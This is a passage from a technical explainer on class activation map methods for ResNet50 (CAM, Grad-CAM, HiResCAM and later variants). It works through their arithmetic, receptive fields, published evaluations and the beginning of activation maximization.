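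A small example shows the arithmetic. Suppose the last layer had only two channels on a 2 by 2 grid,

$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

and the class "dog" had weights of 2 and −1 and a bias of zero. Both channels have a mean of 1, so the logit is $2 \cdot 1 - 1 \cdot 1 = 1$. The class activation map is

$$M = 2A^1 - A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 8 & -2 \\ -2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

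The map's four values add up to 4, and their mean is 1, which is the logit. The gradient is $2/4 = 0.5$ everywhere in the first channel and $-1/4 = -0.25$ everywhere in the second. HiResCAM therefore gives 2, −0.5, −0.5 and 0, which add up to the logit without averaging. Grad-CAM gives the same values before its ReLU.

Setting all the activations in the top left cell to zero lowers the logit by exactly 2, from 1 to −1. At this layer, a cell's term in the sum therefore equals the drop in the logit from setting that cell's activations to zero. Covering the pixels under the cell is a different operation, which also changes the neighbouring cells.

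The agreement also means that ResNet50 needs no backward pass for these maps. Debian's *class_activation_maps.py*, a Keras script written for ResNet50, enlarges the last feature maps 32 times and then applies the final layer's weights and bias at every position, which produces the maps for all 1000 classes at once. Enlarging first is wasteful because the 2048 enlarged maps contain about 103 million numbers. Weighting first would give the same result and leave only one grid of 49 numbers to enlarge for each class. Because the script adds the bias at every position, the mean of a class's map before enlargement is the full logit, including the bias.

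Mapping the probability instead of the logit still gives the same gradient in every cell of a feature map, so Grad-CAM and HiResCAM still match. They no longer match CAM, because their weights now measure the class relative to all the others, and their values no longer add up to the logit. The Keras example code *Grad-CAM class activation visualization* (fchollet, 2020) removes the softmax first, though it uses a different network.

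### From 49 numbers to a coloured overlay

Programs usually turn the map into a picture in three steps: a ReLU, a division by the maximum, and an enlargement to the size of the photograph. The first two have this effect on the example:

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 8 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| After ReLU | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After division by the maximum | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
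| Min-max scaling of the original CAM | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so the two cells that lowered the dog logit now look the same as the cell that had no effect on it. The mean of the rectified map is 2, although the logit is 1. A photograph in which the second channel was zero everywhere would have a logit of 2 and the same heatmap.

Selvaraju and colleagues justify the ReLU by saying that negative cells probably belong to other classes in the photograph. They tested this on VGG-16 by drawing a box around the brightest region and comparing it with the labelled object. Removing the ReLU raised the error from 59.65% to 74.98%. This is good evidence that the ReLU helps to find objects, but not that negative evidence is irrelevant to the score. Replacing every gradient by its absolute value lowered the error slightly, from 59.65% to 58.19%, although this can make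 evidence against a class look like evidence for it. In the dog example, it would turn the weight of −1 into 1 and give a map of 8, 2, 2 and 0 (up to scale). Reversing the sign of the gradient before applying the ReLU, as proposed in a later version of *Grad-CAM*, shows the negative evidence by itself. In the example, this leaves only the top right and bottom left cells.

Dividing a heatmap by its maximum discards the absolute size of its values, as it does for saliency maps. In the Keras example, the model gives a photograph of a dog and a cat logits of 4.61 for "chow" and 4.38 for "Egyptian cat". The code makes a map for each class and divides it by its own maximum, so comparing the two maps can't show which animal had more evidence.

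Min-max scaling, a common alternative, subtracts the smallest value and divides by the range. It keeps the order of the cells but moves the zero point. In the example, the bottom right cell contributed nothing, yet it gets 0.2 because two other cells were negative. Selvaraju and colleagues drew their boxes around regions above 15% of the maximum, so this cell would pass their threshold.

Kim, Choe and colleagues (2021), in *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution*, argue that after such scaling nobody can explain in plain words what a value means. They note that the scaled values don't add up to the predicted probability, that a cell can get a zero even though changing it would change the output, and that adding a constant to all the logits changes the map but not the prediction. These objections mostly don't apply to the unscaled map, whose values are simply shares of the logit.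 Their method, CALM, trains a network to estimate the joint probability of a class and the location of its cue. These values add up to the class probability without any scaling. But CALM loses some accuracy, and because it needs a new network, it can't explain an already trained ResNet50.

Enlarging the map hides its true resolution, because the usual method, bilinear interpolation, fills the space between cell centres with gradual transitions. Enlarging the scaled dog map to 4 by 4 pixels gives a top row of 1, 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The third pixel gets a positive score even though it lies in the top right cell, which lowered the logit. If the program enlarges the map before applying the ReLU, the same pixel gets about 0.06 instead of 0.25.

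In ResNet50 this interpolation turns 49 numbers into 50,176 pixels, so any smooth outline around a bird's head comes from the interpolation, not from the network. Some programs place the value of a corner cell at the corner pixel of the image and others at the centre of the cell's 32 by 32 square, which shifts a highlight there by about 16 pixels both horizontally and vertically. The Keras example colours the small grid before enlarging it. Where a red cell borders a blue one, the colours blend into purple, which isn't on the colour scale, instead of the green that the scale uses for a value halfway between them.

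Zhou and colleagues found signs that a coarse grid makes it harder to find objects. On GoogLeNet, whose last grid is also 7 by 7, boxes from CAM had a localization error of 49.34%, hardly better than the 50.55% for saliency maps from the same network. When they removed some of its last layers to get a 14 by 14 grid and trained it further, the error fell to 43.00%, although the network became slightly worse at classification. They attribute the improvement to the finer grid, but the changed layers and the extra training may have contributed. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) attributes artifacts and lost detail to enlarging the map, and uses the last layer's map to guide a finer but noisier one from an earlier layer.

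### Earlier layers and other endings

The three methods give equal maps because the gradient is the same in every cell. At the output of ResNet50's stage 3, a grid of 14 by 14 cells, the gradient varies from cell to cell. Three more residual blocks lie between that grid and the average, and their ReLUs block the signal in some places and not others, depending on the photograph. CAM can't be used there, because the final weights apply to the last layer's channels. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM can still be used, but they give different maps.

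HiResCAM keeps part of its meaning at earlier layers. ResNet50 consists of linear steps, maxima and ReLUs, so for a fixed pattern of open and blocked ReLUs, the logit is a linear function of stage 3's output plus a constant. The HiResCAM values add up to the logit minus that constant. But the constant changes with the pattern, which varies between photographs, and it includes contributions from batch normalization that belong to no cell. Setting a cell's activations to zero can also change the pattern, so a cell's share no longer equals the effect of removing it. The same problem made the gradient vanish for the saturated function in the previous section.

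Grad-CAM has a bigger problem at this layer in the Keras version of ResNet50, where the stride leaves 147 of the 196 cells with no effect on the logits. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over all 196 cells and multiplies the activations in every cell by that average, so it can make these 147 cells bright. HiResCAM gives them zero because their gradient is zero.

Selvaraju and colleagues also found that maps of VGG-16 and AlexNet locate objects progressively worse when made from earlier layers. They attribute this to cells in earlier layers responding to smaller regions of the image and detecting more local features.

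Grad-CAM can highlight the wrong cell when a network doesn't end in average pooling. Suppose a network instead gives each cell its own weight, and a single channel on a 2×2 grid has activations of 1 and 3 in the top row and 0 in the bottom row. The weights for the class are 4 in the top left cell and 0 in the others. The logit is $4 \cdot 1 = 4$, all from the top left cell. HiResCAM gives that cell 4 and the others 0. Grad-CAM averages the four weights to get 1, which leaves the activations unchanged, so the top right cell is the brightest, with 3, although its weight is zero.

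Draelos and Carin argue against averaging the gradients because it gives Grad-CAM only one number for a whole feature map. That number can strengthen, weaken or invert the map, but it can't treat two cells differently. HiResCAM weights each cell separately, and they prove that its values are exactly the terms in the logit for any convolutional network that ends in a single linear layer, with or without average pooling. They claim no guarantee for either method on networks with several fully connected layers, such as VGG.

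The experiments comparing Grad-CAM with HiResCAM needed networks in which the two methods differ, so they used a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121 with the average pooling removed, trained on photographs of 20 kinds of object. For the ResNet, the distance between Grad-CAM's map and the true terms ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes. HiResCAM's distance was necessarily zero in every class, because it computes those same terms. A comparison by 42 online workers gives a better idea of what the error looks like. For most classes, they more often judged Grad-CAM's highlights to be bigger and more focused on the named object. For dogs, 71% of the answers called Grad-CAM's highlight bigger and 14% called HiResCAM's bigger, but for potted plants the figures were 22% for Grad-CAM and 68% for HiResCAM. Grad-CAM also overlapped slightly better with the outlines of objects. A map can therefore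 look more convincing because it spreads over parts of the object that the network did not use. On an unmodified ResNet50, the two methods produce the same map at the last layer.

The three methods would also disagree if the network used max pooling instead of average pooling, because only the cell with the largest activation in each channel would get any gradient. Average pooling sends the same gradient to every cell during training. *Object-Extent Pooling for Weakly Supervised Single-Shot Localization* (2017) predicts that this produces maps covering the whole object, along with background that is nearby or often appears with it. If so, the ending that makes ResNet50's maps exact may also make the model more likely to use background, such as the leaves around a bird.

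### A network that cannot see the bottom of the image

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested Grad-CAM on a VGG16 that they had modified so that part of the image could not affect its output. They removed the last max pooling layer, which left a final grid of 14 by 14 cells, and permanently set the weights from the bottom nine rows of the grid to the next layer to zero. The remaining five rows still respond to pixels well below them, but the bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the image, had no effect on the output. They trained this network on ImageNet, and the right label was among its five best guesses 87.0% of the time, against 90.4% without the zeroed weights.

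They then made two sets of 100 images, each image with one animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in the part the network can't see. One set joins pieces of ImageNet photographs, and the other consists of generated pictures of one animal on top of another. They scored each map by dividing the size of the values in the invisible part by that of the whole map, measuring size as the square root of the sum of squares. A method that highlights only what the network can use should score 0. A uniform map would score about 49, since the square root of 0.24 is 0.49.

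| Method | Joined photographs | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Grad-CAM often highlighted an animal that could not have influenced the prediction. The feature maps still respond to that animal because the convolutions process the whole image, and only the mask keeps the response from affecting the prediction. Grad-CAM computes each feature map's weight from the unmasked cells, then applies it to the masked cells too.

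HiResCAM avoids this, but its maps are black over the bottom 61% of the image, even though only the bottom 24% is invisible to the classifier. The 37% in between can affect the prediction through the cells above it, so a black area in the map does not show that the pixels there are irrelevant.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove that, for a simple network with random weights and enough filters, Grad-CAM's expected value is positive in the part of the image the network cannot see. But with random weights, positive and negative values are equally likely there before the ReLU, and the average becomes positive only because the ReLU removes the negative ones. The proof is therefore weaker evidence than the experiment with the trained network.

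The failure can't occur in this form at ResNet50's last layer. The masked VGG has a separate weight for every cell of every feature map, so training or a mask can set some weights to zero and keep others. ResNet50 averages each feature map first and has only one weight per map, so it weights all 49 cells equally, and Grad-CAM's single weight per map is exactly right. Taimeskhanov and colleagues note that a single final linear layer has been the dominant design since ResNet. But ResNet has average pooling before that layer, while their proof concerns a network without that pooling, and they leave an extension to ResNets for future work. A mask between ResNet50's last feature maps and its average pooling would bring the problem back, because the gradient would then be zero in some cells and not in others.

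### What the variants change

Later methods mostly keep the weighted sum of feature maps and change the weights. *Grad-CAM++* (2017) aims to cover several objects of the same class in one photograph. It keeps only positive gradients and weights them using second and third derivatives. The logit is linear at ResNet50's last layer, so these derivatives are zero and the formula divides zero by zero. Common implementations avoid this by using powers of the first derivative. Channels with negative weights are dropped, and the map no longer adds up to the logit.

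LayerCAM also sets negative gradients to zero, but it multiplies the rest with the activations cell by cell, as *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) sets out:

$$\text{LayerCAM}^c_{ij} = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \text{ReLU}\Big(\frac{\partial s_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\Big) A^k_{ij}\Big).$$

If one channel adds 1 to a cell of a class activation map and another subtracts 3, CAM gives the cell −2, which the final ReLU sets to zero, shown as black. LayerCAM drops the −3 and shows the cell as evidence for the class. At the last layer, this makes the map a less accurate account of the logit. LayerCAM's cell-by-cell gradient is more useful at earlier layers, where the grid is finer. According to *Rethinking Class Activation Maps for Segmentation* (2023), these layers contain more detailed information about the object, but also more noise.

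*Score-CAM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) weights the feature maps without using gradients. It enlarges each feature map, scales it to lie between 0 and 1, multiplies the photograph by it and runs the network on the result. A softmax over the resulting class scores then gives the weight of each feature map. For ResNet50 this takes 2048 extra forward passes per photograph. The softmax makes every weight positive, so in the dog example the second channel would brighten two cells that lowered the logit. It also exaggerates differences between scores, giving a feature map that scores 5 higher than another 148 times the weight. Scoring masked versions of the photograph is a reasonable test, but the resulting map is not a breakdown of the original logit.

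Dekdegue, Garouani and colleagues (2026), in *Fusion-CAM*, combine a Grad-CAM map with a Score-CAM map. They first set the lowest values of the Grad-CAM map to zero. They then multiply the photograph by each map and take the resulting class score, minus the score of a black image, as that map's weight in a combined map. Finally they weight the combined map and the Score-CAM map in the same way and merge them pixel by pixel. If the two values at a pixel are $L_1$ and $L_2$, their similarity is $S = 1 - |L_1 - L_2|$ and the result is

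$$S \cdot \max(L_1, L_2) + (1 - S) \cdot \frac{L_1 + L_2}{2}.$$

At each pixel, Fusion-CAM's formula gives the average of the two maps' values plus $d(1-d)/2$, where $d$ is the difference between them. It adds nothing when the values are equal and adds the most when they differ by 0.5. For values of 0.8 and 0.6 it gives 0.78, and for 0.9 and 0.1 it gives 0.58, both 0.08 above the average. This contradicts the description by Dekdegue and colleagues, who say the formula strengthens pixels on which the maps agree and averages those on which they don't. Any improvement that Fusion-CAM achieves in tests therefore needs an explanation other than agreement between the maps.

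*DD-CAM* (Khadka, Kacker and colleagues, 2026) looks for the feature maps the network needs to keep its predicted label. It adapts delta debugging, a technique that shortens a program's input until only the part that causes a failure is left. DD-CAM sets feature maps to zero and discards those that can be removed without changing the label, aiming for a set in which removing any single map would change it. Unlike a map of one logit, this method accounts for the choice between classes.

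In VGG the feature maps interact in the fully connected layers, so DD-CAM has to test many combinations. In ResNet50 each feature map adds its own term to each logit, so Khadka and colleagues test each map only once, in sequence. The result isn't always minimal, although they state that it is. Suppose three maps add 2, 2 and −3 to the predicted class's lead over its only rival, for a total lead of 1. Removing either of the first two would reverse the prediction, so the method keeps both. Removing the third raises the lead to 4, so the method discards it. Either of the two remaining maps could now be removed without changing the label, but the method doesn't test them again.

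DD-CAM then weights each remaining map by how much the logit drops when that map is set to zero. In ResNet50 this drop is the class weight times the map's mean activation, so multiplying the map by it counts the strength of the activations twice. If two channels have the same class weight and one has twice the mean activation, that channel contributes twice as much to the logit but four times as much to the DD-CAM map. The selection of channels gives information about the decision that CAM doesn't, but the brightness of a cell no longer shows how much that cell contributed.

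## Which pixels feed a highlighted cell?

A class activation map shows exactly how much each cell contributes to ResNet50's logit, but not how much each pixel does. The 2048 numbers in a cell also depend on pixels outside the 32 by 32 square where the overlay shows them. If the cell over a bird's head is bright, its value may come partly from the leaves beside the head. To tell which parts of the photograph contributed to a cell's value, one has to know which pixels can affect the cell and how much they actually do.

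### How far a cell can reach

A cell's receptive field is the part of the image that can affect it. To find its width, start with a single pixel, $r = 1$, and go through the layers in order. Each layer widens the field to

$$r_{\text{new}} = r + (k - 1) \times \text{step},$$

where $k$ is the width of the layer's window and the step is the distance in pixels between neighbouring inputs of that layer. A window of width 3, for example, takes in one extra input on each side, and each lies one step away. A stride of 2 doubles the step for all later layers. The 1 by 1 windows add nothing, and neither do the shortcuts.

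After the first convolution, each cell depends on a region of the image $1 + 6 \times 1 = 7$ pixels wide, and max pooling widens the region to $7 + 2 \times 2 = 11$ pixels. After that, only the 3 by 3 convolution in each of the 16 blocks widens it further.

| After | Keras version | PyTorch version |
|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 convolution | 7 | 7 |
| Max pooling | 11 | 11 |
| Stage 1 | 35 | 35 |
| Stage 2 | 99 | 91 |
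| Stage 3 | 291 | 267 |
| Stage 4 | 483 | 427 |

The two versions differ because they put the stride in different layers. In stage 4 of the Keras version, a 1 by 1 convolution doubles the step to 32 pixels before the first 3 by 3 convolution, so the receptive field is $291 + 3 \times 2 \times 32 = 483$ pixels. In PyTorch, the first 3 by 3 convolution has the stride and still reads inputs 16 pixels apart, so the receptive field is $267 + 2 \times 16 + 2 \times 2 \times 32 = 427$ pixels. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019) published a software library for such calculations in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*. Its documentation, *receptive field*, also gives 483 pixels for a ResNet50, and 1027 for the deeper ResNet101.

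Both receptive fields are wider than the 224-pixel image. In the Keras version, every pixel can affect every cell. In the PyTorch version, a cell's field extends 213 pixels in each direction from its centre, so the top row of cells can't respond to the bottom ten rows of pixels, and the leftmost column of cells can't respond to the rightmost ten columns of pixels. The other 36 cells can respond to the whole photograph, so the receptive field rules out few or no pixels as the source of a cell's response.

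### Where a cell's centre lies

The overlay also puts the cells slightly in the wrong place. ResNet50's layers pad the image border evenly with zeros, so the first window of every layer is centred on the first position. This centres the top left cell's receptive field on pixel 0, the corner of the photograph. The other centres are 32 pixels apart, at 32, 64, 96, 128, 160 and 192, so no cell is centred in the last 31 rows or columns.

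Ordinary upsampling treats the 49 cells as equal squares of the photograph and draws each value at the middle of its square, at 15.5, 47.5 and so on up to 207.5 along each axis. This places every highlight 15.5 pixels too far right and down. Programs that place the corner cells at the corner pixels get the top left cell right, but they draw the bottom right one at pixel 223 instead of 192 along each axis, which is 31 pixels too far right and down.

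Moving the overlay 15.5 pixels up and left corrects the ordinary version. Mirroring the photograph, flipping its map back and averaging it with the original map also removes the horizontal error. In the flipped map, the centres lie at 31, 63 and so on up to 223, so the average of the two positions is exactly where upsampling draws the cell. The shift is too small to move a highlight from a large dog to the sofa behind it, but it could easily move one from a bird's beak to its throat.

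### Which pixels have a noticeable effect

Pixels in a receptive field don't all affect the cell equally, because a pixel near the centre can reach it through many more combinations of window positions than a pixel at the edge. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2016) proved that in many cases this influence follows a bell curve, so most of it comes from a fraction of the theoretical field, called the effective receptive field.

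*How deep convolutional neural networks lose spatial information with training* (2022) explains the bell curve as diffusion. If all the weights in a filter are equal, each layer spreads a pixel's influence evenly over its neighbours. Over $k$ layers with a stride of 1, the curve's width grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{k}$, while the theoretical field grows in proportion to $k$.

The same idea gives a rough estimate for ResNet50. A window of $k$ equal weights spaced a given step apart adds $\text{step}^2 (k^2 - 1)/12$ to the variance of the curve. If we treat max pooling as an average and leave out the shortcuts, the variances of the layers in the PyTorch version add up to about 2609, a standard deviation of 51 pixels. A square of 32 by 32 pixels around the cell's centre would then supply only about 6% of the total influence. Shortcuts narrow the curve because they pass values up without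 spreading them. If they carried half the signal in every block, the standard deviation would fall to 36 pixels. Trained filters don't have equal weights, so these figures give only a rough scale. They suggest that a cell draws on a region several cells wide, with the strongest influence near its centre.

Measuring the effective field of a trained network requires gradients. *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (2021) backpropagates from one position in the feature maps to the pixels, keeps the positive gradients and sums them over many images. The result is an average, so the pixels that influence a cell in a particular photograph may be quite different.

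*FAME* (Zhang and Günther, 2026) analyses single photographs. For a chosen cell, the method changes the image in up to 500 small gradient steps to push all the cell's activations towards zero. The map is the difference between the changed image and the original, blurred and divided by its maximum. It shows which pixels the procedure had to alter to erase the cell's content.

When a ResNet101 was given a photograph of a bear, some cells drew on a small part such as the head or an ear, while others drew on the whole body and the background. Zhang and Günther also tested face recognition networks of different depths. In the shallowest, each cell drew on a fairly fixed region nearby. In the two deeper ones, cells in the top row drew on the middle of the face instead of the forehead. Zhang and Günther conclude that enlarging a grid of cells to the size of the image is unreliable for deep networks.

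This is good evidence that the square under a cell can be the wrong place to look, but weaker evidence about how often this happens in ResNet50. Zhang and Günther show pictures but don't measure how far the influence extends. The ResNet101 in their main example has a theoretical receptive field more than twice as wide as ResNet50's. Their face networks have no average pooling and keep separate weights for each position, so training can give a cell any role that suits an aligned face, whereas ResNet50 gives all 49 cells the same weights. The method also erases all of a cell's channels alike, including those with almost no weight for the predicted class, so a pixel can be bright in a cell's FAME map without having contributed to the cell's share of the logit.

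FAME can also explain a whole logit, by changing the pixels to lower it. On ImageNet photographs, its maps overlapped the labelled boxes more than Grad-CAM's did (46.09% against 38.76% at the lowest threshold). Removing the top 10% of pixels hurt the network more when FAME ranked them (0.43 against 0.27), but removing 50% hurt it slightly more with Grad-CAM's ranking (2.26 against 2.17). So FAME seems better at finding the few most important pixels, which a map of 49 cells can hardly single out.

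### Each cell as a classifier

*Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (Karjauv, 2026) examines what each cell would predict by itself. The method applies ResNet50's final layer at every position, as the Keras script in the previous section does, so each cell gets its own 1000 logits. Labelling each cell with its highest-scoring class shows whether another class outscores the one of interest there, which a class activation map can't show because it covers one class at a time.

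Karjauv tested this on ImageNet photographs with labelled boxes, counting a cell as part of the object if any pixel of a box falls inside its square. These are the results for a trained ResNet50:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Images with the right label | 80.3% |
| Images with the right label in at least one object cell | 94.3% |
| Object cells with the right label | 33.7% |
| Object cells with the right label when the background is covered | 33.5% |
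| Images with the right label in at least one background cell | 34.5% |
| The same when the object is covered | 28.7% |

The network almost always recognizes the object somewhere in the box, but another class scores highest in two thirds of the cells there. Some of these cells cover only an empty corner of the box, and others may cover a part of the object that doesn't identify the species. Covering the background barely changes the result for the object cells, so on average their correct labels don't seem to depend on the surroundings.

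The difference between 80.3% and 94.3% suggests that averaging often overrides a correct prediction from an individual cell. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that standard classifiers tend to get wrong, ResNet50 labelled only 7.2% of the images correctly, but 38.9% had the right class in at least one cell. Karjauv infers that many failures arise when the network averages the cells. That may be true, but the second figure allows up to 49 different predictions per image, so part of the increase comes from having more chances to be right.

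The background cells are more relevant to the birds and the leaves. When a mask covers the object, the object's pixels can't reach any cell, so the remaining 28.7% must come from the surroundings or the mask. For the jacamar, a tropical bird, covering the bird raised the share of images with a "jacamar" cell in the background from 33.3% to 71.8%. The network may recognize the bird by its foliage, but the mask could also explain the increase.

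A test on a photograph of a garden spider suggests that such increases can be misleading. In the original photograph, ResNet50 labelled the cells on the web "spider web" and those on the animal "garden spider". With the spider covered, several web cells switched to "garden spider". Karjauv then used an image generator to remove the spider, and the web cells went back to "spider web". But covering the same spot in this spiderless picture made some of them switch again, whatever the colour of the mask. The covered patch or its edge was enough to change the labels of nearby cells, which shows that a cell's label can depend on what is beside it. This was a single photograph, and it is still unknown why the cells switch to "garden spider" in particular.

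An experiment with artificial images gives stronger evidence that cells can stay local. Karjauv trained the smaller ResNet18 on pictures of three to five geometric shapes, each picture labelled with only one of its shapes, chosen at random. Because of this random choice, the network's accuracy stayed near the 26% expected from guessing among the visible shapes. Yet 94% of the cells on shapes got the label of a shape that was actually there. By the formula above, this network's receptive field is 435 pixels wide, while the shapes measured only 42 to 68 pixels. A large theoretical field therefore doesn't prevent cells from matching what lies beneath them. But the shapes appeared in random combinations, so neighbouring shapes didn't help to identify them, whereas the surroundings in ordinary photographs often do help, as when leaves make a bird more likely.

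### Networks that confine the evidence

One can also build a network so that distant pixels cannot affect a cell. In the receptive field formula, a 1 by 1 window adds nothing to the width, so replacing all of ResNet50's 3 by 3 convolutions after max pooling with 1 by 1 convolutions would leave a field of 11 pixels. Brendel and Bethge's BagNets (2019) use small receptive fields, so their evidence is local by design. Karjauv cites them as proof that local cues can support strong classification even when the network largely ignores their arrangement.

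In a BagNet, a bright cell means that the small patch beneath it raised the score, and no pixel outside the patch can affect that cell. ResNet50's map comes from the same kind of sum, but its cells can also depend on pixels farther away. The success of BagNets makes it more plausible that ResNet50 also gets much of its evidence from small patches, but doesn't show that it does, because a network with access to the surroundings can learn to use them.

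Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, control the flow of information in ordinary networks. They put four photographs in a 2 by 2 grid, each of which the network classifies with at least 99% confidence by itself, and compute a heatmap for the class of one of them. The score is the fraction of the map's positive values that falls on that photograph. A uniform map would get 0.25. Their three tests differ in what can influence the class score:

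| Test | Input to the convolutions | Cells that count towards the class score |
|---|---|---|
| GridPG | The whole grid | All cells |
| DiPart | The whole grid | Only cells over the target photograph |
| DiFull | Each photograph separately | Only cells over the target photograph |

Comparing DiPart with DiFull shows the effect of receptive fields. In DiPart, a pixel in a neighbouring photograph can influence the score only through a cell on the other side of the border, while in DiFull it can't influence the score at all. Rao and colleagues found very similar results in the two tests for both VGG11 and ResNet18. The supplement to *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* reports that the gradient maps for VGG11 spilled over only into a narrow strip around the target photograph.

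The test is too coarse to prove that cells respond only to what lies beneath them. Each photograph is seven cells wide, and only the cells near a border can take in much from neighbouring photographs. With the bell curve estimated above for ResNet50, about 13% of the influence would come from other photographs, even though each cell would get only 6% from its own square. The tests therefore support reading a ResNet50 map at the scale of half a photograph, but they don't show that one can tell the bird's head from the leaves next to it.

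For DiPart and DiFull, Rao and colleagues also put a second photograph of the target class in the opposite corner, where it had no effect on the score. Grad-CAM highlighted it anyway, just as it highlighted the animals that were invisible to the masked VGG. This mistake doesn't occur at the last layer of an unmodified ResNet50.

GridPG can penalise a map that describes the network correctly. If a grid contains two breeds of dog, the second dog can raise the logit for the first dog's breed because the two share features such as fur. A map that highlights both dogs loses points, even though both may have contributed to the logit. So a highlight outside the labelled object may be correct, and in ResNet50's class activation map it marks a cell that does contribute to the logit.

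In *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) found the same trends in five more networks, including ResNet152. In GridPG, gradient methods did poorly when applied at the input pixels, with positive values almost as likely to fall outside the target photograph as inside it. When applied at the last layer, gradient times input and integrated gradients did about as well as Grad-CAM. Much of Grad-CAM's reputation for finding objects may therefore come from its use at the last layer, where it has to explain only the last few steps of the network.

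Rao and colleagues also tried to recover the contributions of cells from those of pixels. If a cell depends on a limited region, adding up the pixel contributions in that region should roughly give the cell's share of the logit. They blurred the pixel maps and checked whether they did well on the same images as Grad-CAM's maps from the last layer. With a blur of about 32 pixels, the width of one cell, the rank correlation for integrated gradients rose from 0.34 to 0.80 in VGG11 and from 0.18 to 0.63 in ResNet18. For gradient times input, it rose from 0.27 to 0.44 in VGG11 but fell slightly in ResNet18, from 0.14 to 0.13.

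They attribute the difference to batch normalization, which VGG11 lacks. Batch normalization shifts the values in a network towards zero, so the sign of a single contribution is not very informative and much of the score comes from constants that belong to no pixel. A VGG11 with batch normalization behaved like ResNet18, which supports this explanation. ResNet50 has batch normalization after every convolution, so blurring its gradient times input is unlikely to recover each cell's share of the score.

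## What does activation maximization add to a heatmap?

Even a perfectly accurate heatmap would not show which property of the marked pixels raised the score. If the region over a cat is bright, ResNet50 may have responded to the outline of the ears, the texture of the fur or its colour. Activation maximization generates an artificial image that strongly increases a class score or the activation of an internal unit, and people then examine the image to work out what raises that score or activation.

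### Shape, texture or colour?

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) used style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface of another, to make 1280 pictures in which shape and texture disagree. ResNet50 gave a cat with the skin of an elephant a probability of 63.9% for "Indian elephant". Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, ResNet50's matched the texture 77.9% of the time, while people's matched the shape 95.9% of the time. The same architecture was then trained on photographs repainted in the style of random paintings, which makes texture useless as a cue. This network's answers matched the shape 81% of the time. A heatmap could be bright over the cat for both networks, even though one responds mostly to texture and the other mostly to shape.

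Later experiments cast doubt on the figure of 77.9%. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that style transfer puts the new texture on the background as well as on the object. This matters for ResNet50, which averages over all 49 cells, because evidence from texture can then come from the whole picture and evidence from shape only from cells near the object. They also suspect that people leaned towards shape because they answered by clicking on silhouettes. Their own test suppresses one cue at a time in 800 photographs. This is the accuracy that remained, as a percentage of the accuracy on the unaltered photographs:

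| Change to the photograph | Cue it suppresses | ResNet50, basic training | ResNet50, modern training | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffling a 3 × 3 grid of pieces | Overall shape | 83.2 | 94.3 | 96.5 |
| Shuffling a 6 × 6 grid of pieces | Local shape | 27.6 | 61.8 | 76.3 |
| Smoothing that keeps edges | Texture | 79.5 | 86.7 | 97.9 |
| Greyscale | Colour | 92.4 | 94.8 | 99.9 |

The pieces in the 6 by 6 grid are about 37 pixels wide and keep their texture, yet the network with basic training loses nearly three quarters of its accuracy. Texture alone is not enough for it to classify most of these photographs, and Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape. Some of the loss may come from the artificial edges between the pieces. The smoothing also left about half of the texture in place by their measure, so 79.5% probably overstates how well the network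 does without texture. The modern training recipe more than doubles the accuracy that remains after the 6 by 6 shuffle, so what the network relies on depends on its weights as well as its architecture.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, object that many of the repainted pictures are hard to recognize. With all 1000 labels available, convolutional networks gave the shape's label to 4% of these pictures and the texture's label to 21%. Kim and colleagues instead made separate pictures of pure shapes and pure textures, and measured how high ResNet50 ranked the right label for each. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference, its preference for texture was 0.49, against 0.77 with the repainted pictures. But Kim and colleagues took the shapes from classes such as clocks and the textures from classes such as strawberries, because people and networks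 recognize them easily. The result shows that ResNet50 can use either cue, but not which one determined its label for a particular picture of a cat.

### Climbing the gradient

Activation maximization uses the same gradient as a saliency map, but it changes the image and then computes the gradient again. It starts from random noise and runs the image through the trained network, whose weights stay fixed. Backpropagation gives the gradient of the chosen activation $a(x)$ with respect to the pixels, and the image takes a small step in that direction. The procedure usually includes a penalty $R(x)$ on unrealistic images:

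$$x \leftarrow x + \eta \, \nabla_x \big( a(x) - \lambda R(x) \big).$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The result is the image after a few hundred repetitions. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) notes that this search generally finds only a local maximum, so a different starting image can give a different result.

A linear score $s = w \cdot x$ shows what the procedure computes. Without any limit on $x$, one can raise the score forever by making the image brighter. Among all images of the same length $\|x\| = r$, the score is largest when $x$ points in the same direction as the weights:

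$$x^* = r \, \frac{w}{\|w\|}, \qquad s(x^*) = r \, \|w\|.$$

For the score $3x_1 + x_2$ from the first section, the best input of length 1 is (0.95, 0.32), with a score of 3.16. A norm penalty $R(x) = \|x\|^2$ leads to the same direction, because each step becomes

$$x \leftarrow (1 - 2\eta\lambda) \, x + \eta w,$$

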